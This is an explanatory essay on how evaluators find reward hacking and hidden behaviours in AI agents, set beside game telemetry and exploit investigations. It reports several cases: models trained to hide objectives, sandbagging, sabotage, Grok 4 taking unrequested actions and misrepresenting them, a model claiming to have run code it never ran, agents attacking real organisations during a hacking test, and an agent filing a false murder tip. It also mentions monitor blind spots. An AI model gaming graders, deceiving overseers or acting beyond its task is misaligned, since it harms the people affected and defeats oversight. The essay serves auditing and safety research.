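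Leaving known flaws in a task is risky because learning to exploit them can lead to other bad behavior. Beigi and colleagues found that a Hacker trained only to game coding tests also became 22.5 percent more sycophantic, although it was never rewarded for flattery. How far such habits spread seems to vary by model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than they expected to train models to hack using reinforcement learning. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry the habit from one problem to another, whereas OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily when trained on examples.

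Rajan cites one direct comparison of training with leaky and sound tests, which found a difference of only 0.20 points on new coding problems. That experiment measured ability, so it does not show whether sound tests lead to subtler cheating. To find out, developers would have to train one copy of a model in the original environment and another in the repaired one, then look for every kind of exploit in how each behaves on new tasks.

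Developers can run an easier check if they keep a copy of the original environment. After training an agent in the repaired environment, they can run it in the original and see whether it uses the known exploit. If it does, the repair has removed the reward for the exploit but not the agent's tendency to use it. If it doesn't, that is encouraging, though the agent may have recognized the test or may prefer an exploit that nobody has found yet.

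## Experiments with auditing agents and planted behaviors

Evaluators can run an agent in an unrepaired environment to check whether it still uses the exploits that developers know about. To find tendencies that nobody has listed, they have to explore the agent's behavior more broadly. They call this search for hidden or unintended behavior an alignment audit, and another AI agent can now do much of the searching.

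Researchers test auditors by planting faults for them to find, as EA did with its exploring agents. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a particular behavior and not to reveal it. Another team, which doesn't know what the behavior is, tries to find it.

### Games with human auditors

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described one such game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model a reward-hacking objective and trained it to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective. With only four teams, that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19 to 99 percent.

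More data is hard to collect because a team can't play again once it has learned the answer. Auditors also vary in skill, and Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* says it is nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for meaningful statistics.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game about sandbagging, in which models deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities. The game had ten models and one team of auditors, too few to estimate a detection rate. Several techniques looked promising, but the researchers tried them only after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging. The people who read EA's heat maps had the same advantage.

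### Software that can play again

An auditing agent starts each game with no memory of the last one, so researchers can run it on the same model many times. Anthropic built three such agents in 2025.

The first agent investigates a model in depth by talking to it, searching its training data and using interpretability tools, which help researchers read its internal activity. In one example, the agent used these tools to find signs that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed that it did. In the game that Marks and colleagues had given to people, the agent found the hidden objective 13 percent of the time. It tended to stick with its first idea, so Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 percent.

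Four independent copies would have had a 43 percent chance of producing at least one correct answer. The experiment used many more copies, so either they often made the same mistakes or the combining step discarded some correct answers. Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the training-data search were key to winning. It had also used this game while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

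The second agent writes a test for a behavior that a researcher names. In 88 percent of runs, its test could distinguish models that had the behavior from models that didn't. The third agent holds hundreds of conversations at once and looks for anything worrying. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviors, but only after people reviewed many transcripts.

### Fifty-six models to audit

Earlier studies had planted behaviors in only a few models. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56, all based on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each has one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, or subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

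Sheshadri and colleagues made four models with each behavior. They trained two on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displayed the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other two on 40,000 documents about fictional tests of a model that had it. They then trained each model not to reveal its behavior, using a milder method for one model in each pair and a stronger method for the other. Before this step, the models trained on documents revealed their behavior on about 51 percent of prompts. The stronger method cut that to about 2 percent.

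The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, writes up to a fixed length and then makes ten guesses. Another model decides whether any of the guesses is right. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

The most useful tools change how the model produces text. In text completion, the investigator gives the model raw text to continue, without the usual chat format. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's answer. The researchers tried each tool alone and with a helper model that wrote many different prompts.

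| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat plus one of the three tools, without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat plus prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Chat plus user sampling, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Chat plus text completion, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Chat plus a tool meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. An investigator using ordinary chat rarely discovered this, because it had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. With user sampling and a helper, the model itself wrote messages from users who said they worked there, much as if a game had printed the steps leading to its own bug. The investigator then tried the same introduction and identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

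The helper mattered because the investigator used the tools poorly by itself. In two thirds of the runs with text completion but no helper, the investigator never used the tool. When it had prefilling, it often chose an opening that the model would probably have written anyway.

Investigators sometimes had good evidence and still didn't reach the right answer. One model, like the leap-year agent, wrote programs that returned the expected answers to particular tests instead of solving the problem. An interpretability tool pointed to competitive programming problems, but investigators kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Similarly, in the EA experiment, curious agents ran into ten faults but the software flagged only three.

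Success also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behavior. Averaged over all the tools, investigators succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on models that had learned the behavior from documents and received the milder training, but in 22.2 percent of runs on models that had learned it from conversations and received the stronger training. On the second group, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary chat.

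A particular tool's results can change quickly. The honesty tool in the table works by steering, which means adjusting the model's internal activity as it writes. It made investigators perform worse because models admitted to faults they didn't have. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that an improved version succeeded about 83 to 91 percent of the time, compared with 42 to 44 percent without steering. But that test used only the models trained on documents, which are easier to audit.

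AuditBench's scoring is lenient in that an investigator succeeds if any of its ten guesses is right, with no penalty for wrong ones. An evaluator auditing a real model would have to check all ten without knowing whether any was right.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) checked for false accusations by including two harmless models alongside three trained to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. Nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, which made them easier to catch. Even for models like these, catching three out of three is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37 percent.

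### How Petri runs an audit

Petri is an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025 and has used to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool's documentation, describes three models with separate jobs: an auditor, a target and a judge. An audit works as follows:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to explore, or picks one of more than 170 supplied with the tool.
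2. The auditor invents a user and writes the target's standing instructions. When the target uses a tool, such as a command to open a file, the auditor makes up the result.
3. The two models talk for up to 30 turns by default. If the target resists, the auditor can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.
4. The judge reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 qualities, such as unprompted sycophancy. It explains each score by citing particular messages.
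5. Researchers look through the scores and read the transcripts that seem most worrying.

Petri can go back to an earlier point because the user, the files and the tools are all simulated. Doing so serves the same purpose as restarting a game agent from a saved position.

But findings are hard to reproduce when the auditor improvises the world. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that the auditor normally invents new data and user replies in each run. If a target deletes a log file in one run but not in the next, it may have behaved differently by chance, or the auditor may have made the file look more important in the second run. A game tester who repeats the steps in a bug report is at least playing the same level.

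Petri 3.0 deals with part of this problem. According to Anthropic, an add-on called Dish runs the target with the instructions and surrounding software it would have in real use. The new version also separates the auditor from the target so that researchers can adjust each one, and it works with Bloom, a tool for measuring a single behavior in depth. Anthropic handed the project to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, when it released this version in May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

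Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) gives results from the previous version, released in January. For each target, two auditors each ran 181 seeds, producing 362 transcripts, and three judges scored every transcript. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall, though newer models have since replaced both. Grok 4 had an unusually high score for deceiving users. That score led researchers to read its transcripts, and they found that Grok 4 often took an action nobody had requested and then misrepresented what it had done.

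The scores are useful for comparing models but are weak evidence of how often a model misbehaves in real use. Anthropic explains that the absolute figures depend on how many seeds could bring out each behavior, which is largely arbitrary. An attempt to make the scenarios more realistic, so that fewer models recognized a test, also led some models to take less unprompted action, apparently because they missed opportunities for misconduct that were now less obvious. A low score can therefore mean either that the target declined to misbehave or that it didn't notice the opportunity.

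Sheshadri and colleagues also gave summaries of Petri's transcripts to their investigator, and its success rate fell from 35.5 to 30.9 percent. The supplied seeds mostly concerned sabotage, which had little to do with the planted behaviors, and the investigator spent its time on ideas such as self-preservation. The summaries did help with a model that deferred to users who were wrong. The investigator identified that behavior in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17.

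### Novelty without a map

Petri starts from situations that someone has thought of and explores around them. EA's curiosity-driven agents were given no situations to test and were rewarded only for novelty. Researchers have adapted this reward to language models, measuring novelty by comparing texts instead of positions on a map.

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, trained one model to write prompts that made another give toxic answers. Earlier models trained for this had found a few prompts that worked and kept repeating them. Hong and colleagues therefore gave their model a reward with extra terms for novelty:

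*R*(*y*) + λ₁*B*₁(*x*) + λ₂*B*₂(*x*)

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer, *R* is a classifier's toxicity score for the answer, and the λs set how much novelty counts. Two more terms, left out here, encourage variety and keep the prompts close to natural language.

*B*₁ falls as the prompt shares more sequences of words with earlier prompts. By this measure, "Fix the failing test" and "Fix the broken test" are similar, while "Make the red cross turn green" is new, although a programmer might mean the same thing by all three. *B*₂ is meant to detect such similarities in meaning. Another model turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be treated as a direction in space. Prompts with similar meanings should have embeddings with similar directions, and *B*₂ falls as the new prompt's direction gets closer to those of earlier prompts.

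On GPT-2, a small model even then, the method elicited about as many toxic answers as ordinary reinforcement learning, using much more varied prompts. On models trained to follow instructions, its prompts were again more varied and also elicited more toxic answers.

However, the method rewards new prompts, while someone looking for unintended strategies wants new behavior. An agent might respond to a thousand different requests by editing the same test file. Hong and colleagues compared their method with one that rewarded variety in the target's answers, and judged the other method worse because its prompts were less varied. Variety in the answers may be the better goal for finding unintended strategies. The classifier also limits the search, since it doesn't reward surprising answers that aren't toxic.

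More recent work often sorts behavior into a grid. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) starts with 100 prompts and assigns each to one of 625 cells by the behavior involved. The software repeatedly picks a saved prompt, alters it, tries it on the target, and keeps the new version if its cell is empty or it does better than the prompt already there. Coverage is the percentage of cells filled.

That percentage depends on how the researchers draw the grid. If 375 saved prompts fill 375 of the 625 cells, coverage is 60 percent. If the researchers then add a property that divides each cell into ten, the same prompts cover only 6 percent. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026), which uses a five-by-five grid to attack models that grade reasoning, acknowledges that filling such a grid does not cover everything a model could write. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming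 of Large Language Models* (2026) groups prompts by the similarity of their text instead of using a grid, so a new group may reflect new wording rather than new behavior.

A search can still be valuable when its coverage is unknown. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) used automated methods to elicit more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behavior. In one case, a Qwen model claimed to have run code that it had not run. Nobody had planted these behaviors, so the catalog is good evidence that automated search finds real surprises, but it doesn't show how many remain.

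### Finding when reward hacking began

Evaluators can also search through a model's training history. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built an agent that reads a training log and works out when the model started to game its grader.

The researchers planted a fault in the grader so that they would know the right answer. One language model scored each answer for quality, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. The researchers kept the two scores separate. They dated the start of reward hacking to the first step at which the bonus had made the two scores diverge and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. Because this date depends on the thresholds, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most frequent result.

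A small model, Qwen3-4B, learned to exploit the grader in six of eight training runs. In one set of tasks, it started using favored words at step 116 but began praising itself only at step 478. Early in training, answers with the favored words were slightly more likely to be good, so the model learned the words along with the task, while self-praise usually went with worse answers.

The detecting agent saw the tasks, scoring guidelines, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compared early answers with late ones, guessed the trick, and measured how common it was at different steps. Then it repeatedly narrowed the range of steps in which the trick must have appeared. Its best version was within 16 steps of the reference date in five runs and 82 steps late in the sixth. Its errors across the six runs totaled 120 steps, compared with 269 for Claude Code, a general coding agent,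 running Claude Sonnet. Monitors that read the model's reasoning one step at a time missed the hacking entirely in three runs.

Game programmers use a similar method on builds, the successive versions of a game. If build 1 works and build 1,000 has a bug, they test build 500, then repeat this in whichever half must contain the change that introduced the bug. About ten tests are enough, because halving 1,000 ten times leaves about one build. They can then read what changed in that build and undo it.

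The method carries over to training, with some complications. Unlike a wall in a game, which is either solid or not, a model may use a trick in 5 percent of its answers and later in 40 percent, so a search needs many answers from each step. The change may also be gradual, in which case its date depends on the thresholds used. In the run where the agent was 82 steps late, the reference date could fall anywhere from step 301 to step 443, and the agent's answer was inside that range. The date doesn't identify a faulty line of code, but developers could use it to choose an earlier copy of the model, repair the grader and resume training from there.

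### Audits with a mistaken judge

Almost all these experiments rely on a language model to recognize faults, and Wang and colleagues note that such judges tend to favor answers that are long, flattering, or include assurances of their own quality. An audit can go wrong in the same way if the target explains its misconduct politely. Investigators in AuditBench also misread clear evidence, diagnosing sycophancy when Petri's summaries described a model that grew more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on.

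A judge's mistakes matter most when misbehavior is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain misbehavior, and a judge catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 9,900. The judge then flags 585 transcripts, and only about 15 percent of them contain misbehavior. People can weed out the false alarms by reading all 585, but they won't see the ten cases the judge missed.

Using three judges, as Anthropic did for Petri 2.0, helps only if they don't all make the same mistake, such as believing the same polite explanation. Anthropic reported no error rate for the judges, but evaluators could estimate one by planting transcripts of known misconduct among the others. Anthropic's SLEIGHT-Bench, a collection of transcripts that exploit blind spots in monitoring systems, would suit this purpose.

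### Planted and natural behaviors

A high score on planted behaviors is useful only if natural ones are about as easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect their planted behaviors may be easier to find. Training a model for one narrow purpose changes a small, readable part of its internal activity, while a behavior that emerges over months of ordinary training may be more spread out.

Planted behaviors can also be very hard to find. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review the answers. They tried ten standard ways of drawing out the behavior without using that trigger, and the five models showed it no more often than models that didn't have it.

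Kane and colleagues then tried a method that doesn't require the trigger. They trained the model on blatant examples of a suspected behavior but let only a small share of its adjustable weights change. A model that already has the behavior should learn it more easily. To measure this, they divided the behavior's score after this limited training by its score after training all the adjustable weights.

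Kane and colleagues tested the method on behaviors that nobody had planted, using the Qwen model from WeirdChat. Their own test prompts had not brought out the model's invented code runs. With 5 percent of the weights free, the ratio was 0.64 for invented code runs and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. This agrees with the WeirdChat search, a very different method, which had found prompts for the first behavior and none for the other two. But the new method needs examples of a behavior, so it can only check for one that someone already suspects, and it doesn't reveal what triggers the behavior. Kane and colleagues have not measured how often it is wrong.

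Audits of real models have had mixed results. Anthropic's third auditing agent brought out Claude 4's tendency to drift into spiritual bliss, which resembles a pattern seen in Anthropic's office shop. In January 2026, Treutlein and colleagues concluded that Anthropic's audit would probably notice if a current Claude model were openly trying to sabotage the company.

Later, after a series of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for the behavior involved, including a hacking exercise whose faulty setup leaves no permitted solution. An auditor might have invented that exercise before the incidents, but only by considering broken tasks worth exploring.

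## Crash reports and play records from released games

Game studios, like AI developers, discover some serious faults only after release. Far more people play a released game than could take part in any test, but nobody is watching them. So released games automatically send back data, called telemetry, about how people play and how the software fails.

### What a crash report holds

A running program is usually partway through several functions, because one function calls another and waits for it to finish. A stack trace lists the functions that were unfinished when the program crashed, starting with the most recently called. If a game crashes when a player opens a treasure chest, the trace might show a function that copies memory, called by one that adds an item to the inventory, called by one that opens the chest. From this, a programmer can tell roughly what the game was doing without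 asking the player.

A crash report at the game company Ubisoft also records the error type, platform, date and time, and whether the crash happened to a player, an employee or a bot (Weeraddana, Habchi and McIntosh, *Crash Report Prioritization for Large-Scale Scheduled Launches*, 2025). For Xbox and Windows games, Microsoft's *From Crash to Resolution* (2025) also lists the game version, hardware and driver versions. Studios also have to upload symbols, files that turn memory addresses into function names, because a stack trace is close to meaningless without them.

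### How Windows Error Reporting works

Microsoft began collecting crash reports automatically in 1999 with a service called Windows Error Reporting. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, 2009) describes the service's first ten years. By 2009 it ran on about a billion computers, and its servers could handle over 100 million reports a day. Programmers could not read that many, so the service sorted them into crash buckets, groups of reports that probably came from the same fault.

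It also avoids collecting more data than it needs. If the user agrees to send a report, the process is as follows:

1. The computer makes a label from the program's name and version, the component that failed, and the position of the instruction that crashed. It sends only this label.
2. If the service already has enough data about that label, it adds one to the bucket's count and the exchange ends. This happens with more than 90 percent of reports.
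3. Otherwise, the computer sends a minidump, a small file with the stack traces and selected parts of the program's memory.
4. If programmers still can't explain the crash, they can request more from the next computers that report it, such as log files or the program's entire memory.

By default, the service tries to collect three memory files per bucket every 30 days. One team collected 100,000 to investigate a single set of freezes.

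The servers then refine the buckets using about 500 rules. The most important ones decide which function to blame. Each function in the stack trace gets a priority from 0 to 5, and the service picks the function with the highest priority, or the most recent one if several tie. Functions that copy memory get 0 because they are never the root cause, the core of Windows gets 1, and most ordinary code gets 4. In the treasure chest example, the service would blame the inventory function, even though the crash happened inside the copying function.

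### What the reports changed

Glerum and colleagues found that programmers were 4.5 to 5.1 times as likely to fix a bug reported by the service as one reported directly by a person. They attribute this to automatic reports recording the program's internal state, while people describe symptoms. That is probably part of the reason, but the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the service alerts programmers only after collecting enough reports of a problem, which screens out many one-time failures.

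The number of new bugs it exposed is more convincing. Before releasing Windows Vista, programmers had fixed over 100,000 bugs found by tools that analyze code without running it. Crash reports from test versions then led them to 5,000 more. The service also isolated bugs in Windows NT and Office that were more than five years old and occurred too rarely to isolate in a laboratory, as we would expect from the arithmetic of rare faults.

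Some causes become apparent only when programmers compare many reports. In one group of crashes, the stack traces pointed to the wrong code, a part of Windows that records events. But 96 percent of the affected computers had a particular company's device driver, a far higher share than among computers reporting other errors, and the company found the bug in that driver.

The counts help programmers decide what to fix first. In a test version of Office 2010, the 20 largest buckets for each program held 30 to 50 percent of its reports, according to a shorter version of the paper, also titled *Debugging in the (Very) Large*. The smallest buckets, about 90 percent of the total, held only a quarter of the reports.

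However, a large number of crash reports doesn't always mean many people have the problem. In 2007 a piece of malware made the Windows desktop crash and restart in an endless loop, and reports rose to almost 1.2 million a day. Relatively few computers were responsible, and one sent 27,000 reports. Microsoft's guide for game developers recommends dividing the number of crashes by the number of monthly players. Ten thousand crashes is 0.2 per player in a game with 50,000 players and 0.0002 in one with 50 million. But this rate is the same whether the game crashes a hundred times for one player or once for each of a hundred players.

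Users also don't send every report. Glerum and colleagues believed that users submitted 40 to 50 percent of error reports on Windows XP and 70 to 80 percent on Vista, which let people agree once to send all future reports.

### Grouping too much or too little

Ideally, each bucket would contain all the reports of one fault and no others. In Microsoft's *Microspeak* (2020), the programmer Raymond Chen describes two ways this goes wrong.

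A "bucket bug" occurs when many different faults end up in one bucket. In Chen's example, a program sends every unexpected error through the same error-handling function. The service attributes all of them to that function, so the bucket looks like one huge problem and programmers have little idea where to start.

The opposite problem, "bucket spray", can occur when the label includes something that keeps changing, such as a time or a build number. Each crash may then get its own bucket, so a fault that occurs tens of thousands of times a day can produce tens of thousands of buckets with one report each. Because none of these buckets is large enough for the service to alert anyone, a very common fault can go unnoticed.

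Both failures were common at Microsoft. The shorter paper estimates that up to 14 percent of the reports of Windows itself crashing in 2008 were in buckets that mixed faults. Glerum and colleagues estimate that for four Office programs, up to 18 to 37 percent of reports, depending on the program, were separated from others with the same cause. These figures are upper limits, partly because every bucket with a single report was counted as a mistake.

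Unity, whose game engine many studios use, faced the same tradeoff with crashes in its editor, the program in which developers build games. Igor (2017) explains in *Lessons from automating crash handling at Unity* that the company was receiving about 6,000 bug reports a month, more than its testers could reproduce. Unity first grouped crashes only if their whole stack traces matched. This sorted 20,000 reports into 13,000 buckets, about 1.5 reports each, which saved very little work.

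Whole traces can differ for trivial reasons. If a function calls itself five times before one crash and six times before another, the traces don't match, even though the fault may be the same. Grouping by only the most recent function avoids this, but it may combine unrelated faults. For example, a function that looks up an object's position might crash because the physics code gave it a deleted object, or because the animation code did.

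Unity therefore grouped crash reports at two levels. It removed repeated calls and system functions from each trace, and counted reports as the same "crash" if their remaining traces were nearly identical. It then put all crashes in the same function into one bucket. This grouped 80,000 reports into 22,000 crashes and 4,500 buckets. On average, a bucket held 18 reports and about five crashes. The largest held 4,500 reports, 250 times the average.

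A developer could start with the largest bucket and check whether its crashes had one cause or several. The figures don't show how many buckets were right, and Igor notes that a person still had to make the final decision about duplicates. Grouping AI agents' conversations is harder still, because text has no stack trace.

Changes to a program can also disrupt the grouping. Microsoft's guide advises developers to check a fix against the original bucket before closing the case. But Chen warns of "failure shift", in which a change gives the same fault a new label. The old bucket stops growing, as if the bug were fixed, and a new one appears that looks like a regression.

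### Crashes that spread after launch

A browser maker can learn which crashes matter from the previous version, released a few weeks earlier. A big game may have only one major launch, after years of development, and most people play it in the first weeks. Weeraddana and colleagues studied whether Ubisoft could predict the worst crashes before that launch. They used data from two big-budget Ubisoft games, built on the same engine and released three years apart.

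For the first game, the researchers compared how often developers and testers met each type of crash before release with how often players met it afterwards. They rescaled each set of counts so that the most common type scored 1 and the least common scored 0. The median score was 0.00016 before release and well below 0.0001 afterwards. The effect size (Cliff's delta) was 0.93, where 0 means the two sets overlap completely and 1 means they don't overlap at all. Ignoring ties, a random pre-release score would be higher than a random post-release score about 96 times out of 100.

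This means that a few types dominated the players' crashes far more than they did the testers'. The testers' counts could still have put the types in the right order. Suppose testers met three types of crash 50, 20 and 10 times, and players met them 1,000,000, 300 and 100 times. The order is the same, but the middle type's score falls from 0.25 to 0.0002. A studio that relied on the testers' counts would work on the right crash first, but would greatly underestimate how much more common it was than the others.

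Weeraddana and colleagues then grouped the crash types by how their counts grew after release, and found three main patterns:

- Mild crashes, the great majority, affected only a few players.
- Outbreaks spread rapidly soon after launch, and developers could see them within days.
- "Time bombs" looked mild at first, then suddenly spread to many players.

A time bomb might come from a fault in a part of the game that most players reach late, or from a later update. Whatever the cause, developers can't recognize it from its early count.

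The researchers called outbreaks and time bombs "viral". In practice, they counted a crash type as viral if its total count or its highest daily count passed a threshold set with Ubisoft's operations team. Only 0.6 percent of crash types in the first game qualified, and about 2 percent in the second.

To predict the second game's viral crashes, the researchers took the top three functions in each stack trace, which Ubisoft's staff had found were usually responsible. CodeLlama, a language model for code, turned these functions into an embedding, a list of numbers of the kind also used to compare prompts. The method flagged a crash type in the second game if its similarity to a viral type in the first was at least 0.99. The researchers also trained conventional machine-learning models on the first game's crashes, using details such as the platform and the components involved.

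| Method | Share of flagged types that went viral (precision) | Share of viral types flagged (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| Similar stack trace | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Machine-learning models | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Flagged by both | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Flagged by either | 0.29 | 0.54 |

If a game had 5,000 crash types and 100 of them were going to spread, the similarity method would flag about 120 types, including 53 of the 100. Choosing 120 types at random would find two or three of the 100 on average. Some of the false alarms were also worth fixing, since 11 percent of them reached at least half the threshold for total crashes.

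The method was less successful at finding the crashes that did the most damage. The viral types it caught accounted for only 40 percent of all viral crashes, although a typical type it caught was nearly twice as common as a typical type it missed. Weeraddana and colleagues attribute the low share to a single type with an exceptional number of crashes. They call that type a false positive, but only a type the method missed could have lowered the share.

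So before launch, a studio should move a crash up its list if it resembles one that spread in an earlier game, even if testers have seen it only once. The evidence comes from one pair of games with the same publisher and engine, so the method may work less well for other pairs. It is also unlikely to work for crashes in features that the earlier game didn't have. No method can rank a crash before launch if nobody has triggered it, so the studio still has to keep watching after launch for crashes whose counts are small but rising.

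### Faults that don't crash the game

Windows Error Reporting can also report some faults that don't cause a crash. Programmers can write a rule into their code, and the program sends a report if the rule is broken. But a player who finds a way to duplicate a valuable item may not break any such rule, and has a good reason not to tell the studio.

Such exploits can show up in a game's economic records. In August 2005, people duplicated currency in the online game *EverQuest II* and tried to sell it on the game's official exchange. Slashdot's *Crackers Slam EQ2 Economy* (2005) cites a company representative who said the amount of money in the game rose by a fifth in about 24 hours. "We have a lot of alarms for this kind of thing," he said, and all of them went off. The company removed most of the money within about a day.

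Those alarms worked because the change was sudden. If the same increase had taken six months, the money supply would have grown by only about 0.1 percent a day, which is easy to mistake for ordinary growth.

People often notice an exploit before an alarm goes off. Amazon shut down all trading in its online game *New World* after players posted on the official forums about a way to duplicate rare items, according to Kotaku's *Amazon's New World Pauses Economy Again To Stop Cheaters*. Michi (2026), in *Under Attack*, describes a similar case in *Prosperous Universe*, an online trading game he develops. While checking whether one person was running more than ten accounts, he noticed that one of their ships had far more fuel than should have been possible. He found that players could create almost unlimited fuel when transferring several materials at once, and he fixed the fault that day.

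Soon afterwards, someone alerted him to a player trading enormous amounts of fuel. He first suspected the old exploit, but the player's company was only a few minutes old, so there had to be another exploit. He looked for weaknesses and couldn't find it. After another attack, he went through the database's record of everything the attacker had done and managed to repeat the steps, which involved ship flights, where he had not thought to look. Unlike a crash report, which shows where a program stopped, this record let him reconstruct how the player had reached the fault.

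The attacks created about 10 billion units of currency. The increase was visible in a chart of the money supply, but it was smaller than Michi had expected because deleting the attackers' accounts also removed their money.

### Free materials in *EVE Online*

The space game *EVE Online* had an exploit that lasted much longer. The game's developer, CCP, published a detailed investigation by several employees in *War makes thieves and peace hangs them* (CCP Lilith, 2009).

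Players in *EVE* can build starbases that manufacture materials. A silo supplies a raw material to a reactor, which turns it into something more valuable and passes it to a second silo. A control tower runs this process once an hour. The exploit worked as follows:

1. The tower starts with structures that receive nothing from any other, such as the first silo, and then follows the links between structures.
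2. To save computing time, programmers had made the tower skip any reactor that had no incoming links. They assumed that a reactor without supplies could never be running.
3. A player waited until a reactor was running, then removed its incoming links.
4. The tower now skipped the reactor, so the game never updated its record that the reactor had produced something in the previous hour.
5. The second silo relied on that record and added another batch. It did so every hour, although the reactor was using no raw materials.

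This is a good example of an emergent bug. Skipping an idle reactor is a sensible way to save time, and players need to be able to change links. The fault appeared only when someone changed the links of a running reactor. Each free batch went into the silo like any other, just as the grader in the calendar example recorded an ordinary pass.

### Four years without detection

CCP believes the exploit had been possible since it introduced starbases in November 2004. Players reported the reactor bug twice from late October 2005 and again in late October 2007. Staff treated each report as an isolated problem. One of the early reports led to a formal bug report, but the testers closed it because they couldn't reproduce the bug. At the time, CCP had no procedure for ensuring that a report included the steps to reproduce a bug. The 2007 report was correctly filed as an exploit, but nobody opened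 an investigation.

CCP Games finally discovered the exploit from another player's report rather than from economic statistics. Its *Update regarding the Starbase exploit* (2008) says staff read the report on December 7, 2008, five days after the player sent it. They found 232 reactors producing free materials at 178 starbases owned by seven player-run corporations. CCP destroyed the starbases and eventually banned 134 accounts.

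CCP's estimate of how long players had been using the exploit kept growing as it restored older data. A week after the discovery, its chief economist dated the first use to March 2008, as Egan (2008) reports in *CCP Games on the extent and impact of EVE's starbase exploit*. Five days later, CCP had evidence of use in January. By February 2009, it had concluded that players had used the exploit on a small scale until 2007 and on an industrial scale from late 2007 or early 2008.

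CCP estimated the profit at 6 to 12 trillion ISK, the game's currency. Its calculation from the reactors running at the time of discovery gave 6.7 trillion, about 0.7 percent of a year's trade. But Egan reports an early estimate that the exploit accounted for roughly 35 percent of the market for ferrogel, a material used in advanced ships. The damage therefore looked trivial across the whole economy but severe in the ferrogel market.

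Even the ferrogel figures were hard to interpret at the time. Demand had been growing for years, and an expansion in December 2007 raised it further, so rising trade seemed normal. Players also used most of the free materials in their own manufacturing or traded them outside the open market. Once CCP knew who the exploiters were, it could separate the trades of the ten biggest from everyone else's, and their effect from June 2008 was then obvious.

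Once the programmers understood the fault, they could list every case with one database query for reactors that had no incoming links but had recorded output in the last hour. A more general check that no starbase produces more than its supplies allow might have caught the exploit years earlier, much as EA's boundary around a map caught the flying character. The check would need exceptions for moon mines, which are supposed to produce materials without supplies.

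CCP instead announced that it would monitor individual items and automate the search for anomalies, and it began asking players for any missing steps in their bug reports. Monitoring items has an advantage over monitoring players because players can divide their activity among many accounts. IEEE Spectrum's *Playing Dirty* describes how Richard Thurman broke the rules of *Ultima Online* by using 30 computers, each with its own account, to play automatically. He kept changing their network addresses so that the game's operator would not notice how much cooked chicken he was selling. Sales figures for chicken would have included all 30 accounts, but would not have shown who controlled them.

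## Usage records and incidents from AI agents at work

An AI agent that pursues an unintended strategy usually finishes its task normally, and the software around it records a success, as in the calendar example. Unlike a studio whose game crashes, developers then get no signal that something went wrong, so they have to search through runs that look ordinary or wait until someone notices an effect elsewhere.

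The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report* describes a serious incident discovered during a routine test of AI agents' hacking ability. On July 28, 2026, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. Some of the agents in the test had been acting against real people and organizations.

### A false tip about a murder

Another incident that month went unnoticed for much longer. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled out a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), its task was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. By that standard, the run probably looked successful, because the agent had found a form and completed it.

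*Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip. Anthropic notified the police on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after the agent submitted the form. The police hadn't known about the tip either. They found it in the website's records with a spam label, which had kept it from reaching investigators.

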